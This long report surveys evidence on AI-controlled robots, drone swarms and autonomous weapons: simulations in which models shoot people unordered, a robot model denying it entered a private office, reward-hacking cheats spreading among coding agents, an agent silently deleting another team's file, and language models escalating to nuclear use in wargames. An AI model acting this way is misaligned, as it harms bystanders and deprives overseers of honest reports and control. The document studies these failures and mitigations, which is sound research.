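AI models have also used violence without orders in simulation. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models control of a simulated robot that carried a gun and told them only to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance, then carried on with the delivery. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker.

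Some people would defend the second shooting, but the robot's owner had not asked for that use of force. Three other models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, never shot anyone. If each of them also had 30 runs of a scene, its true rate of shootings in that scene could still be as high as about 10 percent. The researchers chose both the weapon and the provocation, so none of these rates measures how a robot would behave on an ordinary delivery.

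Other experiments have found the opposite problem, in which robots obey instructions they should refuse. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), models controlling a pair of real robot arms seldom refused unsafe requests, including some that could have started a fire. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models controlling a robot do not always refuse requests they would refuse in conversation. Its samples are small, and each task had only one wording. The paper also suggests that models would refuse more often if they recognized a test, so robots in real use might comply more often than those tested.

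A robot that carries out a harmful order is still under its commander's control, so these results are weak evidence for the long-run risk. They are more relevant to hijacking, because a robot that obeys its commander's harmful orders will also obey a hijacker's. They also suggest that an army can't rely on testing a model in conversation to learn how it will behave in a vehicle.

*SayDo* (2026) compared how six models behaved in chat and when controlling a simulated robot, using eleven tasks and giving the models the same information about the hazard in both settings. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent with the robot. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the other three stayed level, the open-weight models' average rose by about 66 percentage points. This is especially worrying for drones, because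 a drone that must keep working under jamming cannot depend on a model in a distant data centre. Its makers would need a model they can install on board, and open-weight models are an obvious choice.

Closed models also have problems when they control robots, often because they misread their surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when they only answered in text, but when controlling a simulated robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. This fits the earlier argument that a machine is more likely to cause harm by misreading its surroundings than by developing a new purpose.

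In the same experiments, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. Supervisors of large fleets depend on what the machines report, so they could be slower to notice a problem if a robot conceals a breach. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the rates do not describe normal use.

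### Cheating that spread from agent to agent

The evidence on groups comes almost entirely from software agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation with the evaluator METR.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most careful experiments on how misbehaviour spreads. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. The total counts an agent once for each round it worked, so there were fewer separate agents.

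Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which could be passed only by giving a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Agents cheated if they wrote code that gave the wrong answer in order to pass.

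In some experiments, the agents worked in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Each submission was labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. The figures below come from several of the experiments.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
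| A team record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on one problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |
| An empty record on both problems | 32% |

Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In teams of 4 and 16, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, but only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The sentence was true and sounds harmless, and a military programmer could easily write one like it.

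Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply show the other agents a method that works. Agents copied identical code more often when the record labeled it as accepted, which supports the first explanation. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the remaining copying, since the agents knew an auditor had penalized the method.

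Many of Vaid's agents copied code that the record marked as a violation. This is worse than the earlier water-truck example, in which the other drones copy an error that nobody has caught. An army that corrected a false entry might also have to remove it from the shared record, though Vaid leaves testing whether removal works to future research.

### Spread through networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent could see unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared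 with 2 percent for the rest.

The comparison of 44 with 2 percent may overstate the effect of the neighbours. Only the planted cheater was assigned to cheat, so a network with many cheating agents may have had a problem on which cheating was easy, which would raise the rate for every agent in it. The experiments that varied only the contents of the record do not have this weakness and also found strong copying.

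By contrast, all 3,055 agents that worked on the second network problem followed the rule, although their networks also contained a planted cheater. They made up a third of the agents in the network experiment. A single cheat can evidently spread widely or not at all in the same kind of network, depending on the task, but two problems are far too few to show which outcome is more common.

Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. In the networks, these warnings held the cheating rate to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

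However, warnings largely failed once the cheat was labeled "accepted" in the record. After a warning, 82 percent of agents still cheated if the cheat had that label, compared with 20 percent if it had no label. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. A drone force could similarly have a separate sensor confirm each reported hit before the report reaches the rest of the group.

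Whether agents cheat after seeing an accepted cheat depends heavily on the model. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17 to 58 percent for one of OpenAI's models and from 9 to 86 percent for another. Four-fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the headline figures describe that model much better than they describe AI in general. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

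### How much the models differ

A wider comparison also shows large differences between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and files the results under "loss of control". GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. At the high end, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. Three of these four models come from Google, so knowing who made a model is not enough to predict its behaviour.

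Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An unmanned system could make a similar mistake, for example by clearing a congested radio channel that a rescue team needs.

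The low rates at the top are good news, but they don't settle the matter for large groups. Suppose 200 agents each do one task and each has a 0.8 percent chance of cheating, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them cheats is

1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80,

or 80 percent. Whether that remains one incident or becomes a hundred depends on how readily the others copy it. An army would need to know both rates before it used a model in a swarm, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

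Rankings also change with the test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's runs, but according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), it cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Buyers should therefore be wary of treating a model's score on one test as a fixed trait.

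### From software agents to drones

Most drones in service run much narrower programs than any of these models, typically an autopilot and perhaps software that recognizes vehicles. Such a drone cannot read a teammate's work and decide to imitate it, so Vaid's findings barely apply to it. It can still share a fault with every other drone of its type, but that risk does not depend on general AI.

The findings would begin to apply if armed forces let general models choose a group's actions during a mission. For now, the models' slow responses are an obstacle, though less so for a model that plans than for one that pilots. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, lists delay and lower reliability as current limits but predicts that engineers will overcome them. It suggests that such models may soon be able to control any robot connected to the internet.

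The members of the group would also have to see one another's results. Designers have good reasons to allow this, because it keeps drones from wasting missiles on targets that others have dealt with. Success would also have to be measured by a flawed automatic check. Suppose the earlier drones, whose objective was to keep enemy radars switched off, used software that recorded a radar as "suppressed" whenever it went silent. One drone might find that circling at a distance was enough to get a success recorded. The others would see this in the shared record, and the whole group might soon do the same.

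Much cheating by drones would probably be harmless in this way. A shortcut is dangerous only if it is violent, as with the drones that had to keep a road clear. Vaid's agents could pass dishonestly without hurting anyone, so their behaviour does not show whether they would copy a teammate's killing as readily as they copied its code.

Opinions differ on how much cheating at small tasks reveals. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that it is a warning about settings where more is at stake. The British government's AI Security Institute similarly warns, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that a deployed model that pursues its goal by unauthorized means may cause harm. It found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. The robot experiments offer little reassurance that models would take more care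 when lives depend on it, since several models took less care with a physical hazard than with the same hazard described in text.

Even if these results transferred fully to drones, they would support only one of the five steps, divergence from intent. Vaid's agents could each use their tools at most 20 times before they had to finish, and nobody had to find and stop them afterwards. In a swarm of drones run by language models, bad behaviour could spread from one drone to the others, but with an equally strict limit the swarm could still land within an hour.

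## Wargames and simulations of autonomous forces in a crisis

In the experiments so far, failures occurred within one group of machines. With two opposing groups, a battle could start that neither government ordered if each side's systems react to the other's faster than people can judge what is happening. This could happen even if every machine worked as its designers intended.

Altmann and Sauer (2017) give an early, full version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* and conclude that states should ban such weapons. Altmann is a physicist and Sauer is a scholar of international relations. Both belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control.

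### How two forces could set each other off

Suppose two countries are in a dispute over a strait, and each has an armed swarm close to the other's. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Commanders on both sides fear that an attack could destroy their swarm within seconds, so they let its software respond without human approval.
2. One swarm's sensors detect something that looks like an attack, such as a glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, or a sudden turn by the other side's drones.
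3. The software fires back, because a swarm that waits may not survive to shoot.
4. The other swarm's software detects a real attack and responds to it.
5. The first swarm now has good evidence of an attack, and the exchange grows.
6. People learn what has happened when both sides have already lost vehicles, and perhaps lives. Each government's records suggest that the other side started it.

The machines may run out of ammunition within minutes, but human commanders can keep fighting the war over what the machines did, even after regaining control of them.

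Neither army can properly rehearse this encounter, because each can test its swarm only against a guess at the enemy's software. The US National Security Commission on AI warned of this kind of untested interaction in 2021.

Whether an exchange grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side replies. In a very simple model,

*F* = *F*₀ × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ

Here *F*₀ is the force of the first attack, *a* and *b* are the ratios of each side's reply to the attack it has just received, and *F* is the force after *n* rounds. If both sides reply with 20 percent more force than they received, then *a* × *b* is 1.44, and after twelve rounds the force is almost 80 times the original. At two seconds per reply, that takes 48 seconds. If one side instead replies with 30 percent less, *a* × *b* is 0.84, and after twelve rounds the force has fallen to about an eighth. Real weapons run out of ammunition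 and don't reply in fixed ratios. But the model shows that one cautious side can sometimes calm an exchange, even if the other overreacts.

In a similar case in 2011, according to Altmann and Sauer, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until they had raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. The increase took weeks, and nobody bought the book before one of the sellers stepped in.

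Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to cases in which both sides have autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that such weapons would also make conflict between major powers more likely to begin. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers expects fewer deaths on its own side and so less opposition at home. It may therefore start small conflicts that it would otherwise have avoided, and some of these could grow. By their reasoning, better weapons would make this problem worse because they could replace more soldiers. Their argument rests on political incentives, and the paper does not test how leaders behave.

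### The flash crash comparison

The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices and the shares of some major companies suddenly collapsed. High-speed computer trading played an essential part, according to Altmann and Sauer. Automatic circuit breakers then suspended trading and prevented a further slide.

The crash is good evidence that programs with different owners can together produce a result none of the owners wanted. The comparison fails for how the crash ended, because war has no regulator that can halt both sides at once. A country that paused its own swarm would risk the enemy not pausing. Even in markets the remedy is imperfect, and Altmann and Sauer noted in 2017 that smaller crashes and interventions still happened daily.

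During the Cold War, missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers hours, so people had time to check a warning. That time partly substituted for a trading halt. Early-warning systems on both sides gave false warnings of nuclear attack, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds and once because somebody had loaded a training tape. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of American missiles was a malfunction and reported it as one. Two swarms a few hundred metres apart would leave no time for such a judgment.

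However, the comparison with markets exaggerates the danger in some ways. Trading programs interact all day, and their orders cross the market almost instantly. Drones have to fly to their targets and carry few weapons, and armies often spend a crisis under orders not to shoot. A drone flying at 20 metres a second needs more than eight minutes to cover ten kilometres. Missiles are much faster, but distance can still give people some of the time that a trading halt gives a market. The comparison is strongest for forces that are already very close together.

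Governments could also agree to limit encounters between swarms. Altmann and Sauer consider such a deal between the leading powers, but doubt that any of them would accept the loss of military capability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests a more modest Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It would give rivals a forum for sharing information about autonomous systems. That could make an accident easier to explain afterwards, but would not stop one in progress.

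### Games with unmanned forces

No two countries have confronted each other in a crisis with autonomous forces, so researchers have used wargames. RAND, an American research institute, ran the most direct test. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview with lead researcher Yuna Wong, describes a future in which China dominates its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have autonomous systems. Wong says the machines escalated "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

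*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), the report on the game, attributes inadvertent escalation to the machines' speed. It also predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals meant to de-escalate.

The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. Handing decisions to a machine can make a threat more believable because the leader can no longer easily back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility this way. Leaders therefore have a reason to delegate besides jamming and the number of drones, and it would be strongest in a crisis, when delegation is most dangerous.

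Experienced players of the RAND game found the loop plausible, but the game can't show how likely it is. The result of any such tabletop game depends partly on the designers' assumptions about how quickly the machines react and what they do. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended further games.

A later game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, set in the South China Sea six years in the future, also included large unmanned forces on both sides. An American carrier group came to help the Philippines, and the United States and China both deployed many small submarines, boats and drones. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), the experts' main conclusion was that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their unmanned vehicles even if China did not.

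Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. The current rules are poorly suited to uncrewed vehicles, since some call for precautions that these vehicles cannot take, such as posting a lookout, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. The experts' conclusion agrees with the simple model above, in which one side's restraint can be enough. But it is a policy judgment, and Breaking Defense does not report a comparison between games played with and without the rules.

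A more controlled game gave a less alarming result. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 game in which 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, managed a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, this knowledge made no statistically significant difference to how the players responded, and more than 60 percent of each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures.

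CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory and rightly objects that most claims to the contrary had never been tested. But its own game did not test whether two sides would keep escalating in response to each other either. The rival's moves followed a script, so it could not respond to the players, and the players had time to talk. With 29 people in two groups, the game could also have missed all but a large difference between the groups. CSIS itself expects gaps in knowledge about an enemy's algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

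All these games share some weaknesses. The scenarios are invented, and the players know that nobody will die. Games are also expensive, so researchers rarely repeat one often enough to separate the effect of the machines from the effect of the particular players. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that games give players a strong bias towards action. People who come to play a crisis want something to happen, which probably makes escalation look more likely than it is.

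### Language models as decision-makers

Language models can play the same game hundreds of times, which partly solves the problem of small samples. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared them with people in a game where small Chinese militia vessels harass an American carrier group near Taiwan. Players first decide how much freedom to give a new AI weapon to fire by itself. They then learn that it has killed members of the militia, and choose what to do next.

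In the game, 107 national security experts played in 21 teams, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately simulated whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose 8 about as often. When deciding how to use the AI weapon, GPT-3.5 chose fully automatic fire more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 more often chose automated targeting only.

Payne describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the results are mixed. The models were more willing than the experts to escalate in the first move and showed no clear pattern in the second. They chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

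The researchers compared games with and without the president's three priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, to limit damage to the ships and to avoid escalation. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels about 17 more times per 100 games, despite the instruction to avoid escalation. Perhaps the first two priorities favored shooting. Describing all the simulated players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no detectable difference.

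Some teams of experts were told that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. This had no statistically significant effect on their choices. The results tended towards an effect, but 21 teams were too few to confirm it.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put several language models in charge of states in simplified conflicts. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the models tended to recommend escalation for unclear reasons, set off arms races and in some cases called for the use of nuclear weapons. Payne objects that studies of this kind are too simple to show how reputation and learning affect a long crisis.

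Payne's own simulation had 21 games and 329 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in seven kinds of crisis. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Each model led a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table gives the share of those sides that reached or passed each level of escalation.

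| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of the games, but that figure includes alerts and posturing and does not mean that they used the weapons. The models could also choose among eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. They sometimes reduced the violence, but no model chose a concession, even when it was losing badly.

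The part of Payne's simulation most relevant to unmanned systems is its accident rule, which occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more extreme one. The leader knew this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way. In one, the model had chosen nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into an all-out attack. An accident with a drone swarm would look just as deliberate to the other side. But the rule did so much harm here because GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions, and the same accident during a quiet patrol would have started from a much lower level of escalation.

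GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons more often under a deadline, doing so on every side it led, compared with 17 percent of the sides it led without one. No crisis was played both with and without a deadline, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The deadlines were also set in turns, and none of these games tested decisions that had to be made within seconds.

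These were older models, and Payne asked them to lead countries. A model that flies drones would have a narrower task and fewer options, so it could behave better or worse. The results may also depend heavily on the design of the game. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan Strait exercise in December 2024 in which an AI version of the US National Security Council played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation, while the human version consistently escalated. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that AI is more warlike than people.

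Games about the vehicles themselves tend to cover only the battlefield. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game about fights between companies of soldiers. To test the loop, researchers would need to combine the two kinds of game, with two separately written sets of drone software fighting at full speed in a simulator while human leaders who see only delayed reports try to stop them. Because the software could run thousands of times, researchers could also measure how often the fighting escalates.

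### Losing machines instead of crews

Unmanned systems might also make a crisis safer. A government that loses a drone has no deaths to avenge or prisoners to recover, so it can take its time responding. Breaking Defense contrasts two incidents. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew after an emergency landing. In 2023 Russian pilots forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea, and no one was killed or captured. Neither incident led to war, however, so the contrast is evidence that crews make a crisis more painful, but weaker evidence that drones keep one from escalating.

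The RAND game provides some further support. Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Wong says the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and made it a different game. This suggests that the players had taken the loss of machines more calmly, although it is one observation from one game.

Attacks can also become more likely when no crew is at risk. The RAND report concludes that crewed systems may be better than unmanned ones at deterring an enemy, presumably because attacking a crewed system carries a greater risk of retaliation. Altmann and Sauer likewise argue, citing a 2016 CNAS wargame, that unmanned systems have already made leaders more likely to use force where the risk to a crew would once have held them back.

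Unmanned forces can raise the risk of war by making rivals readier to start a clash, and lower it by making them more restrained after one. Suppose that two rivals with crewed forces have ten armed clashes in a decade, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming a war. On average, one war would result. If unmanned forces halve that chance but triple the number of clashes, the expected number of wars rises to 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. If the number of clashes rises by only half, it falls to 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is unknown whether unmanned forces make war more or less likely overall.

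The calming effect also depends on people being away from the fighting. In both the CNAS game and the game by Lamparth and colleagues, the unmanned or AI-enabled weapons operated around an American carrier group with thousands of sailors aboard, so a fight that began between machines could quickly kill someone.

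## What deployed and tested systems have done

Drones that choose their own final targets have probably killed people already, but no armed unmanned system is publicly known to have kept operating for long against its owners' wishes. Most armed drones in service are much less autonomous than the long-run argument assumes. Software flies part of the route or the end of the attack, and a person decides what to hit. Groups of drones that coordinate among themselves are rarer, and the groups that armies and companies have shown in public are small.

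### Who picks the target

The most common form of targeting autonomy in the war in Ukraine is terminal guidance, the "last mile" software that takes over after a pilot marks a target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold in less than a year, and that a human still makes each decision to strike. In the ministry's test of products from seven companies, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 500 metres in 25 seconds, which leaves little time for the software to go wrong.

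At least one Ukrainian company has tried using attack drones without a human operator. In 2024 ten of its quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The company's owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, called the setting "Terminator Mode". In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he describes a drone with no video feed or other connection that kills whatever it sees in a particular area. Like a landmine, a weapon with that instruction does not distinguish a soldier from a medic or a farmer.

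The account comes from a manufacturer who wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting. A later article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), still treated the test as unconfirmed. The drones sent back no video, so someone must have established the deaths another way. Kokhanovskyy says the company has not repeated the trial.

There is better evidence about a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when about six small winged drones flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian experts believe that nobody was steering the drones, according to Meduza's (2026) summary of an investigation by The New York Times. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. Each type of wreck the experts examined contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few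 hundred dollars. Its memory held images of the terrain for navigation, and code that the experts say showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. The experts say a person programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and the software was to pick out a target there, such as a propane tank.

Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall and that its wreckage killed the three people, so the drone may never have reached the object it had selected.

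Several things weaken this evidence. The reporters photographed computers from two drones that had failed to explode, not from the one that killed. Nvidia told the newspaper that its modules have many uses. The missing antenna rules out a remote pilot, but the drone could still have been flying to fixed coordinates. The claim that it chose its own target therefore depends mostly on the code. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators could still read the code because it was not encrypted, but outsiders know its contents only through officials from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

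If the officials are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon by most governments' definition. It was not out of control, though, because a person had sent it to a civilian petrol station in a city and, as far as anyone knows, it worked as its owners intended. The case still matters because a drone without an antenna cannot receive an order to stop, so Russia could not have recalled these drones if it had noticed a mistake after launch. The harm was limited only because each drone could attack just once.

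Ukraine is testing similar weapons. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that a drone that chooses targets without a radio link has taken part in test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but has not yet entered mass production. Small Wars Journal reported a few weeks earlier that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack; this rule against ordinary use has evidently not prevented testing.

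An older case, from Libya, is weaker evidence. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had hunted retreating fighters in 2020. It described these weapons as able to attack without a data link to an operator. News reports soon called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel had not established that the drones were in that mode at the time, or that such an attack killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator has to choose the target.

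In a January 2026 test in Sweden, a BAE Systems drone with software from Scaleout flew over a snowy range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission and its limits and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), which retells a TechRadar article. According to the headline of that article, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

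This exercise resembled the bounded missions that are the best safeguard against a failure to stop. But the drone kept its connection throughout, so the test does not show how it would behave after losing it. One successful flight over snow, where a vehicle is easy to see, is also very little evidence of how often the software would pick the wrong object.

### Groups that attack together

Israel's army used a group of small drones in Gaza in May 2021 to find Hamas fighters and help attack them. Writers often call this the first use of a swarm in combat. It is not publicly known how much of the coordination the drones did themselves, so they may have been a true swarm or a group coordinated by people. Svitlyk (2025) reported in *Ukraine Deploys Swarms of Autonomous Drones* that Ukraine had also begun to use swarms in battle.

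Even so, many of the most advanced drones still attack alone. Auterion, a drone software company, says that drones running its software have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, all of them flying singly, according to a Bloomberg report retold by InternetUA (2026). The InternetUA article also describes a group attack that the company staged on a farm in Maryland.

In a demonstration that also served as publicity for Auterion, an operator launched five quadcopters, used the lead drone's camera to select five separate points on an old British tank, and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges, and one of them caught fire. The operator had chosen the target and the five aim points, so the software decided very little beyond how to reach them.

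In January 2026 one operator in Florida assigned three Auterion drones to three inflatable tanks, and the drones destroyed them with live explosives, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Auterion told the journalist John Biggs that it had demonstrated swarms of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps. In a British test in Wales, two of the eight drones scouted ahead while the others tracked targets, and a human approved the strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026).

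Chinese reports claim that one soldier can control 200 drones. One person could plausibly have that many in the air, since a single operator supervised 174 vehicles in the American OFFSET exercise of 2021. But that would not show that the soldier could notice a fault in one drone or recall the group under jamming.

| System | Kind of evidence | Who chose the target | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli drones in Gaza, 2021 | Combat | Not public | Not public |
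| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Combat | A pilot | Usually one |
| "Terminator Mode" drones, 2024 | Test in combat, described by the maker | Software, within an area | 10 |
| Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Combat, described by Ukrainian investigators | A person chose the site, software the object | About 6 |
| BAE drone in Sweden, 2026 | Test | Software, within human limits | 1 |
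| Auterion drones in Florida, 2026 | Test with live explosives | A person | 3 |
| Drones in Wales, 2026 | Test | Software proposed, a person approved | 8 |
| Auterion drones in Maryland, 2026 | Publicity | A person | 5 |
| Chinese swarm | Publicity | Not public | 200 |

Nobody has publicly shown a large group of drones that both coordinates and chooses targets without a person, and the long-run argument depends on that combination. The drones that reportedly chose their own targets flew alone or had no link to one another, while a person chose or approved the targets for the groups known to coordinate. This separation may not last, since Meier of Auterion says the technology already allows the whole process to run without a human. Auterion lets its customers decide whether to use it that way and, Meier says, will not take part in the debate over whether they should.

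Armies are preparing for larger groups of unmanned systems. The US Army tested drone swarms and autonomous trucks at Fort Bragg in August 2026, and in October it ordered the creation of a command for autonomous systems (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). The Fort Bragg tests included an anti-drone turret that fired only with a human's authorization.

Evidence from Ukraine also suggests that armed forces can do without much autonomy. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the Ukrainian drone boats which effectively neutralized Russia's Black Sea Fleet were mainly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each. The US Navy wanted boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. If remote-controlled boats can win battles at a tenth of the price, some navies will keep using them, at least until an enemy finds a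 way to jam the signal.

### Attacks on the wrong target

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are still the clearest cases in which an automated weapon killed people on its own side. In both, the system showed an enemy missile that was not there, and three airmen died in total. The crews could see what the system showed but had no easy way to tell that it was wrong. Each mistaken engagement ended when the Patriot missile hit, so no weapon remained to recall.

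A more recent error of this kind occurred in June 2026, during a trial in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge competition. Bloomberg reported that the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting, and that some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. An official believed the drones had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert. Human commanders rejected the targets, and nobody was hurt.

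The recognition software misjudged the vehicles, and, in a separate failure, the drones proposed targets outside the area they were permitted to attack. A boundary should work even when a drone misidentifies vehicles. It is unclear whether a separate control would have blocked a strike outside the boundary if a commander had approved one. If not, preventing either error from leading to a strike depended on the commander's judgement.

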